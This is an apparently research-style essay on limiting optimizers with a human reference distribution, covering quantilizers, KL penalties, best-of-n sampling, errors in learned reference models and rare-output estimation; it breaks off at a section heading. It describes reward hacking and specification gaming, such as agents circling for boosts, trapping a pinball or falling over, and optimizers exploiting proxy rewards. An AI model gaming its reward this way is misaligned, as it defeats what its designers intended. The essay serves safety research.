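# When a human reference distribution fails to limit an optimizer: errors in learned behavior models and heavy-tailed reward errors

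## Limiting an optimizer by tying it to human behavior

Anchored optimization methods limit what an AI system will do in pursuit of a goal. The system seeks high reward but may move only so far from a reference distribution, which gives a probability to every available action and usually describes what people would do in the same situation. One of the cleanest forms is the quantilizer, from Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". A quantilizer picks at random among the best-scoring fraction of human actions, whereas an ordinary optimizer picks the single best-scoring action available. Developers of language models mostly use another form, in which they subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the system's behavior departs from the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I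 Wouldn't Do*, name ChatGPT as the most prominent example.

The mathematics behind both forms is short. It gives real guarantees, which depend on assumptions about the human data and about the reward.

### Why hard optimization finds the errors in a reward

Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the system a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled one small spot to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew large legs and fell over.

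Let U be the proxy reward of an action, V its true utility (what the designers want) and X the reward error, so that U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same split. The optimizer ranks actions only by U, so an action can rank first because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. A wider search covers more strange actions, including some for which nobody has checked the proxy.

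*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its research fellow Taylor, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of a human trader's trades sets off a crash, which does damage of 1,000,000 in the same units as profit. The human's average damage is 1 per trade, which a test on human trades would hardly pick up. Suppose also that the crash trade is the most profitable one available. An agent that maximizes profit makes that trade every time, so its average damage is 1,000,000. Profit is exactly as accurate a proxy as before, and the damage is greater only because the agent chooses trades differently.

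The problem can also arise without an action as unusual as this one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose result Cohen and colleagues cite, showed that when resources are limited and the reward counts only some of the things people care about, optimizing it can, in plausible settings, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes as measured by all of those things.

Human behavior helps limit an optimizer because it contains information that the proxy lacks. A trader who would never think to list "do not crash the market" as a goal still avoids crashing it.

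### The quantilizer and its cost bound

The reference gives action $a$ probability $\pi_0(a)$. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, best first, and keeps the top ones until their total reference probability reaches a chosen fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. If an action straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability needed to reach $q$. It discards the rest and multiplies the kept probabilities by $1/q$ so that they add up to one. At $q = 1$, it imitates the reference. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the reference gives some probability.

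Taylor's cost bound follows in two steps. An action above the line has its probability multiplied by exactly $1/q$, an action below the line drops to zero, and a straddling action ends up somewhere between. So for every action,

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q},$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost at all. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

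The quantilizer's expected damage is at most $1/q$ times the expected damage of acting like the reference, which is a factor of 10 for $q = 0.1$ and 100 for $q = 0.01$. In the trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer makes the crash trade once in 100,000 trades, for an average damage of 10, and the 0.01-quantilizer makes it once in 10,000, for an average of 100. Both averages equal the bound because the crash trade is at the top of the list.

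The result is attractive because the designers need not know what the cost is. The proof uses only the sign of $c$ and its average under the reference, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. It also addresses a standard objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do the work, since a maximizer will certainly clear any threshold. A quantilizer can build one at most $1/q$ times as often as the humans in its reference would.

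Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same protection earns more proxy reward. If a policy's expected cost must never exceed $1/q$ times the reference's, whatever the cost function, then the policy can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does, because the cost function might put all its weight on that action. The quantilizer earns the most proxy reward within this limit by giving each action its maximum allowed probability, starting with the best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

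If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference, so there is almost no protection against a harm that only the whole sequence causes. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In principle, the agent can avoid this problem by quantilizing over entire courses of action, as Carey does for tasks with many steps. Then no course of action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the reference, but the agent has much less room to improve on any one step.

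### When the bound is worth having

The bound needs a cost that is never negative, and it is useful only if the average cost under the reference is small. Carey's paper applies these conditions to a reward with errors. The natural cost is the error $X = U - V$, the amount by which the proxy overrates an action. It is non-negative if the proxy leaves out harms but never leaves out benefits. Carey also requires that $X$ average at most $k$ over human behavior, reasoning that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions if the demonstrations show them. The quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least its expected proxy reward minus $k/q$.

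If the proxy can underrate an action, but by no more than some amount $b$, a weaker guarantee survives. Add $b$ to the error, which makes it non-negative with an average of at most $k + b$, apply Taylor's bound, and take $b$ off again. The possible loss is

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

For $k = 1$ and $b = 1$, this is 19 at $q = 0.1$ and 199 at $q = 0.01$. When the proxy never underrates anything, the corresponding values are 10 and 100.

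Quantilizing loses its advantage outside this case. Carey proves that if the proxy overrates actions by at most a fixed amount but may underrate them without limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating humans, not from any policy in between. Maximizing has a guarantee here because no action can be worse than its score by more than the fixed amount. If errors can be unboundedly large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than humans do and another less often. An adversary can put a huge hidden harm on the first action and an equally large hidden benefit on the second, so that they cancel under human behavior and the demonstrations look fine, while the policy causes more harm than benefit.

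How often the favorable case holds is a judgment call. It fits a narrow task with a known way of cheating, because cheating only makes the true result worse than the score, but it fits poorly when an agent's actions have large, distant effects, both good and bad. Suppose half of all ordinary human actions eventually do harm of 1,000, the other half do good of 1,000, and the proxy measures neither. The effect of human behavior then averages zero. But if the top tenth of actions by proxy reward are all harmful, the 0.1-quantilizer does harm of 1,000 every time. Taylor also identifies this weakness, in scenarios where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

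Even in the favorable case, imitation can be better than quantilizing. Imitation guarantees the reference's average proxy reward minus $k$, so a quantilizer has the better guarantee only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than $k/q - k$. With $k = 1$, the top tenth of human actions ($q = 0.1$) must beat the human average by more than 9, and the top hundredth ($q = 0.01$) by more than 99.

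Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately bad proxy, using recordings of human play as the reference. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a goal quickly, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true utility subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to raise a score, exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got more true reward than these optimizers in every task. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than the imitator in Hopper, but quantilizers did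 somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks.

Pinball is the odd result, because it is the only one of the three where the error meets the theorem's conditions. Carey suggests two reasons why the quantilizers might fall short in practice. First, they had only samples from the human distribution, and the neural networks only approximated the distribution that the definition calls for. Second, there were few samples, with 380 recorded games of pinball and 3,835 runs of Hopper. One percent of the Hopper runs is about 38.

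### The KL penalty and the KL budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, starts from a base model that has learned to predict human writing. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of its answers, and then train the base model to score well on the reward model. The answers on which the reward model learned its scores came from somewhere near the base model's ordinary output, so developers have a reason to stay there: a reward model is a poor guide to text unlike anything in its training data. They keep the policy close with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

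$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference is the average, over the actions the policy takes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an action to the reference's. It is measured in nats. Suppose an observer watches the actions to work out whether the policy or the reference produced them. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence for the policy that the observer should expect to gather when the policy did produce them. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 10, so its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

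The KL penalty puts the divergence into the objective, with a weight $\beta$ that sets how much reward one nat is worth:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. When $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer includes the reference, and nothing prevents the model from losing abilities it had before training.

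A KL budget instead caps a policy's divergence from the reference over a whole episode, such as one complete answer or an agent's entire period of operation. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence of an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. A policy that diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats at each word of a thousand-word answer reaches 10 nats by the end. Penalties and budgets overlap in practice, since some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

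In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues compared an explicit KL penalty with early stopping. They trained on a proxy reward and measured the result with a separate reward function that stood in for the true reward. As optimization increased, the true score rose and then fell, roughly following a parabola. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), they found that at a given KL divergence the penalty produced more proxy reward than early stopping, but no more true reward. This suggests that true reward depends on how far the policy diverges, and that the penalty is mainly one way to limit that divergence.

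### The reference reweighted by reward

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $U = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

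The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Training with a KL penalty therefore approximately updates the base model on the information that its output is good. The update is approximate because the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, and training moves it toward $\pi^*$ only gradually.

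A quantilizer multiplies the probabilities of its chosen actions by a fixed $1/q$, whereas the KL-penalized policy multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward and has no cap. In the trading example, suppose every ordinary trade has a proxy reward of 1 and the crash trade has a reward of 50. With $\beta = 10$, the crash trade becomes about 134 times as likely relative to the other trades as it is under the reference, which still leaves its probability at roughly 1 in 7,500. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is about 44 billion, and the policy makes the crash trade practically every time. The policy changes from rarely making the crash trade to nearly always making it at around $\beta = 3.5$. A designer who does not know how high the proxy reward can go cannot tell in advance which side of that value a chosen $\beta$ is on.

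### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a cruder method that needs no training. It draws $n$ actions from the reference, scores them with the proxy reward, and keeps the best one. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its probability under the reference. So best-of-$n$ has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, and Taylor's argument again bounds the expected cost at $n$ times the reference's. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.40 nats for $n = 10$ and 3.62 nats for $n = 100$. These figures are lower than the quantilizer's 2.30 and 4.61 because best-of-$n$ has no sharp cutoff and sometimes keeps a mediocre action when all the draws are mediocre.

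The LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Best-of-$n$ is easy to build and approximates a quantilizer, but it can take a lot of computation, since a cap of 1,000 requires 1,000 draws for each decision.

### Why a KL limit looks reassuring

If the reference gives an action probability zero, the exponential formula does too, however high the action's reward. A policy that took the action would have infinite divergence from the reference. For actions that are merely very unlikely, the divergence grows with their rarity. Few other measures of distance have this property. If a policy moves one percent of its probability onto an action that the reference takes once in a million times, this adds 0.08 nats of divergence. If the reference probability were $10^{-100}$, the same move would add 2.25 nats. Total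 variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, is practically the same in both cases, so a limit on it would permit both actions about equally.

The KL penalty also avoids a fault that Carey finds in many ways of combining imitation with optimization. An algorithm that picks one action by a weighted sum of reward and likeness to humans gives no guarantee against hidden harm when actions are continuous, because any single action then has probability zero under the reference distribution, and the harm could lie entirely in the chosen action. A policy that always takes that action has infinite KL divergence from the reference distribution, so the penalty excludes it.

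Limiting KL divergence from the reference rules out actions that are impossible under it. Cohen and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely. For rare actions, this depends on the size of the budget, and a small budget allows more than one might think. With a budget of 2.30 nats, the same as the divergence of the 0.1-quantilizer, the trading agent can make the crash trade one time in five. This is possible because the KL divergence is an average of log ratios, and the policy does nothing unusual the other 80 percent of the time.

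| Policy | Largest probability ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the crash trade | Average damage per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
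| Worst policy within a budget of 2.30 nats | about 203,000 | 2.30 | about 1 in 5 | about 203,000 |
| Maximizer | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | certain | 1,000,000 |

### Two assumptions

In all of these calculations, the reference distribution is a model trained to imitate a finite record of what people did, and every limit above is a limit on distance from that model. The first assumption is that the model is accurate, even about actions so rare that the record contains no example of them. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to the model and still be arbitrarily far from the people the model imitates.

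The other assumption is that extreme reward errors are rare enough under the reference that an optimizer limited to a small KL divergence from it cannot produce a large amount of error. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

These two assumptions can fail independently, and fixing one may not fix the other. The quantilizer's cap of $1/q$ still holds when the error is heavy-tailed, as long as the average cost under the reference is small. But the cap does not help if the reference gives a disastrous action a thousand times the probability that people would.

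## Why learned models of behavior are least accurate about rare actions

If an action is rare enough, neither a reference model's training nor the record of human behavior it learns from keeps the model's probability for that action close to the correct value. The way a language model computes probabilities adds another error, and the people in the record may not be trustworthy.

### What a surplus costs in training

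Developers usually train an imitator by maximum likelihood: they adjust the model so that it gives the recorded actions as much probability as possible. With a large record, this amounts to minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m) = \sum_a h(a)\,\log\frac{h(a)}{m(a)},$$

where $h(a)$ is the probability that people take action $a$ and $m(a)$ is the model's probability for it. A KL penalty averages over the policy's actions. Here the average runs over people's actions, so an action that people never take adds nothing to the sum, whatever probability the model gives it. The surplus still costs a little, because it has to come out of the probability of real actions. If the model puts a total of $\delta$ on acts that no human performs and shrinks everything else in proportion, the divergence is $-\log(1-\delta)$, which for small $\delta$ is almost exactly $\delta$. A surplus of 0.000001 costs about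 0.000001 nats.

For a single rare action, with everything else kept in proportion, the cost is about $m - h + h\log(h/m)$. Some values:

| People's probability | Model's probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.0000010 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.0000010 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.0000059 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | infinite |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.0019 |

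Overstating the probability of a one-in-a-billion action a thousandfold adds about a sixth as much to the training loss as understating the probability of a one-in-a-million action a thousandfold. Both errors add far less than halving the probability of something people do one time in a hundred. A network of limited size has to accept some errors to reduce others, so it does best by getting common actions right. The loss doesn't depend on how much damage an action does, so overstating the probability of a trade that causes a crash adds as much to it as overstating the probability of a typing error by the same amount.

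Cohen and colleagues note that a small $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)$ is typically all that imitation can achieve, and they give an example of how weak a constraint this is. Suppose people ($h$) never take some action, while the model ($m$) and the policy both take it with probability 0.005. Then $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)$ is about 0.005 nats, and the policy's divergence from the model is zero because the two are identical. But the policy's divergence from people is infinite, and it would still be infinite at any smaller positive probability.

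### What a finite record cannot settle

Even a large dataset may provide little evidence about whether a rare action has probability zero or a small positive probability. A record of a million trades without a crash is only 2.7 times as likely under a model that gives crashes probability zero as under one that gives them a probability of one in a million per trade. Compared with a model that gives them one in 100 million, the ratio is 1.01. If the true rate were three in a million, a million trades would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no crash, so the record rules out only higher rates at 95 percent confidence.

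*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the same problem for estimates made by sampling from a model. If an output's probability is well below $1/n$, the estimate from $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. This difference matters for a KL limit, because a policy that always produced the output would diverge from the reference by 23 nats in the first case and 46 in the second.

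The number of relevant examples is also much smaller than the size of the record. A record of traders' behavior can show how people act in a banking panic only through the panics those traders lived through. For a situation outside the record, the model's probabilities come entirely from how it generalizes.

### Small errors in every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

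$$m(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Language models compute token probabilities with an exponential, which is never zero, so every token keeps some probability in every context. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If such a model gave each token a surplus probability of one in 100 million, the total would be about 0.0005 at each step, and about 38 percent of thousand-token answers would contain at least one token drawn from this surplus.

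Errors in a model's token probabilities multiply over a particular sequence. If the model gives each of twenty tokens twice the probability that people would, it gives the whole sequence about a million times the probability that people would.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested where LSTMs and transformers misplace probability. Both gave too little probability to sequences from the language they were learning, especially rarer ones, even though likelihood training penalizes this error more heavily than giving too much. Both gave too much probability to ill-formed text that the researchers made by scrambling rare sequences.

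### What truncated sampling removes and leaves

Researchers first noticed this problem in the poor quality of generated text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Holtzman and colleagues, reports that models trained by maximum likelihood produce bland or repetitive text when a program searches for their most probable output. Sampling from the full distribution also gives degenerate text. They blamed the problems with sampling on the distribution's unreliable low-probability region and proposed cutting it off.

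Nucleus sampling draws only from the nucleus, which *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen $p$. Every other token gets probability zero, and the probabilities in the nucleus are scaled up to sum to one. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and $p$ is 0.95, the first three are kept, with new probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625.

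*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why discarding unlikely tokens helps. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero true probability. For example, if a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001, then any token it rates above 0.001 must be one that people sometimes use. The paper also uses a known cause of error, the softmax bottleneck. The models in Wu and Hilton's study compute all 48,262 token scores from only 512 numbers, so they cannot set the scores independently. Using this restriction, the paper proves that certain tokens have nonzero true probability without any threshold. A sampling method based on this result beat threshold methods, in automatic and human evaluations, at open-ended writing with little randomness.

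In the example of the thousand-token answers, truncation would remove the stray tokens, provided they all fall outside the nucleus. If the model assigns 10 percent probability to a token that people choose 1 percent of the time, truncation only makes that token slightly more likely. Truncation also doesn't prevent harmful sequences of ordinary steps, such as a series of ordinary sell orders that can crash a market. Twenty tokens with probability 0.3 each form a sequence with a probability of about $3\times10^{-11}$, yet every one of them can be inside the nucleus.

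Truncation also removes rare actions that are correct. If an operator presses the emergency stop once in ten thousand shifts, as they should, a cutoff at one in a thousand removes that action from the model.

Changing how tokens are sampled leaves the model itself unchanged. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) repeats a point from Welleck and colleagues, that a sampling strategy alone does not solve the modeling problem left by maximum likelihood. A KL penalty that uses the model's untruncated probabilities still permits the behavior to which the model gives surplus probability. Welleck and colleagues instead changed the training with their unlikelihood method, which adds a loss term of $-\alpha\log(1-m(c))$ for each unwanted token $c$, where $m(c)$ is the model's probability for $c$ and $\alpha$ is a weight. This acts directly on surplus probability, but for a token with probability one in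 a million, the term is only about $\alpha \times 10^{-6}$. The method also requires someone to specify which tokens are unwanted.

### Whose behavior the text records

Even a model that fit its training text perfectly would still differ from trustworthy people wherever that text differs from how they act. Cohen and colleagues assume that the imitator learns from the actions of a trusted policy, such as randomly sampled humans, who can be trusted at least to avoid the particular outcomes at issue. They describe the base models behind current language models as purely predictive. Wu and Hilton's models learned from C4, a collection of web pages, and CodeParrot, a collection of code. Web pages include fraud, fiction about murderers and wrong advice.

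How often an action appears in text also differs from how often people do it, since many more people write about market crashes than cause them. More text of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of how often people write about an action, but that doesn't correct the error in estimating how often they do it.

A behavior that is rare on average can still be likely in some contexts. Suppose one page in 100,000 comes from an author who wants to do harm. An accurate predictor will assign harmful behavior a low probability averaged over all pages, but a high probability after a prompt that resembles pages by such authors.

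### Estimating rare outputs

Developers can compute the probability of any one fixed text by multiplying the model's token probabilities. When a harm can come in countless wordings or in response to countless inputs, they have to estimate its probability instead. Wu and Hilton tested methods for making such estimates on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, they ran a model on $2^{32}$ samples, about 4.3 billion, to find how often each token was the top prediction. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

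Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distorted distribution in which the rare output is common, then weight each input that produces it by the input's original probability divided by its probability under the distorted distribution. A third method doesn't search for examples. It records the model's internal state on $n$ inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent. It then counts how many of the resulting $n^2$ artificial states produce the rare output. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, and a simple bell-curve fit barely beat guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still favor methods that don't search for examples, because searching is sometimes hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input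 that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Before ranking the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because many of the estimates were exactly zero and the scoring rule could not handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They reran the benchmark with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

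Their own method reaches a rare event in stages that are each easy to sample. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive events that each happen one time in ten. The method had lower bias than the recombination method but more scatter from token to token. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the other methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Anyone checking a reference distribution for dangerous actions would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

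These experiments used single tokens, random inputs and tiny models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers from models that people use. They asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each, and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These counts depend heavily on the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. A judge that mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of the questions even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

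To avoid so much sampling, they shifted each model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the samples to correct for the shift. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The probability of a harmful answer also depended heavily on how a question was worded. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of $1.3\times10^{-7}$ of giving a harmful answer to one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 paraphrases, which was not written as an attack, raised this to 0.28.

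Reweighting can also miss rare behavior, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes as under-coverage. Suppose the original model produces one type of harmful answer once in 100,000 times, but the unsafe version almost never produces it. Most runs then miss that type completely, and in the occasional run that includes it, a single answer gets an enormous weight.

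### Forecasting at the scale of use

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how bad the worst case will be after release, when a model answers far more queries than anyone tested. It gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behavior in question. It found that the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries, and that their logarithm follows a power law.

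Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-10}$ and the riskiest in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-8}$. The exponent shrinks by a fifth with each factor of ten, giving $10^{-6.4}$ for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about $10^{-5.1}$ for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in a test set.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query, 72 percent of predictions across all their settings were that close, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical fit. Small risks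 add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the probability that at least one does is 63 percent. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kind of queries as the testers, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt. They also found the results sensitive to which queries were in the test set.

All of these methods estimate the learned model's probabilities. Measuring the model's error would also require people's probabilities, which remain unknown for actions that don't appear in the data. A good estimate of the model's probabilities is still useful. If developers knew that a learned reference caused some defined disaster with probability at most $10^{-9}$, Taylor's bound would limit a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ to causing it with probability at most $10^{-7}$, whether or not the reference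 resembled human behavior. But they would have to define the disaster first, and much of the appeal of human behavior as a reference was that it covered harms nobody had thought to define.

### References that are too sure of themselves

Learned references can also err by giving almost every action too little probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows this in simulated robots. The reference was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations to predict a bell curve over actions in each state. The variance was small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but fell to nearly zero away from them, where the network had no information and should have been unsure. Maximum likelihood training does not reward a correct variance in states that are missing from the data.

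The KL penalty then becomes enormous. For two bell curves it includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of the policy and the reference and $\sigma_0^2$ is the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient, the signal by which the policy learns, grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. To check this, they fixed a reference whose mean action achieved 60 percent of the best performance and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the gradients exploded and training became unstable. Smaller values caused numerical overflow.

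Because probabilities sum to one, an overconfident reference that gives some actions too little probability must give others too much. In an unfamiliar state, it puts nearly all its probability on a single guess, which may be an action no expert would take, and the penalty then pulls the policy toward that action. Rudner and colleagues saw competing methods settle at mediocre performance, which they attribute to copying such poor actions.

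Several standard remedies failed. Extra terms in the training objective did not prevent the collapse, and averaging several networks prevented it only partly. A floor of about 0.01 under the variance prevented the most extreme values but added no information to the reference. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its data, did work. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference the same mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time, and varied only the source of the variance. The trained policies succeeded at most 20 percent of the time with variances from neural networks, and nearly always with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process was slower. On a running task with 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

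The Gaussian process helps because its distribution widens in situations the demonstrations don't cover, which lets the policy explore there. That suits a simulated hand, which can fail to open a door many times without causing harm. But when the reference is meant to keep an agent away from dangerous actions, the wider distribution makes those actions more probable in the same situations.

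## How an optimizer magnifies mistakes in the reference distribution

Optimizing a policy against a learned reference magnifies only some of the reference's mistakes. If a model gives slightly too much probability to both gibberish and a harmful but profitable trade, the optimizer makes the gibberish rarer and the trade more common. How much more common the trade becomes depends on whether the designers cap the probability ratio, as a quantilizer does, or limit the KL divergence.

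### The cost bound with a learned reference

Taylor's proof never uses the fact that the reference describes people, so it works just as well with a learned model $m$ in place of the human distribution $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_m[c] \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_h[c] + \sum_a \big(m(a)-h(a)\big)\,c(a)\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the harm people would really cause, and the second is the harm the model wrongly attributes to them. The quantilizer's bound multiplies both by $1/q$. In the trading example, people cause a crash once in a million trades, for an average damage of 1. If the model's rate is one in 100,000, the average damage under the model is 10, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 to 100.

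The training loss partly limits the second term. Let $E$ be the set of actions that people never take, and suppose the model's divergence $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)$ is $\varepsilon$ nats. Grouping actions never increases a KL divergence, so $-\ln(1-m(E)) \le \varepsilon$, and $m(E)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that a quantilizer takes an action in $E$ is then at most $\varepsilon/q$, which is 1 percent when $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.01$.

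The guarantee gives no protection if $\varepsilon$ is as large as $q$, because every action the quantilizer keeps might then be one of the model's errors. This easily happens with long outputs. A model that diverges from people by 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over a thousand-token answer, which allows $m(E)$ to be as high as 0.99995.

Carey's guarantee changes in the same way, because $k$, its allowance for how much the proxy overrates actions on average, must now hold for the model's behavior. If the model's surplus raises $k$ from 1 to 2, the average proxy reward of the top hundredth of its actions must exceed its overall average by more than 198, instead of 99, for quantilizing to have a better guarantee than sampling from the model directly.

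### The price of a rare act in nats

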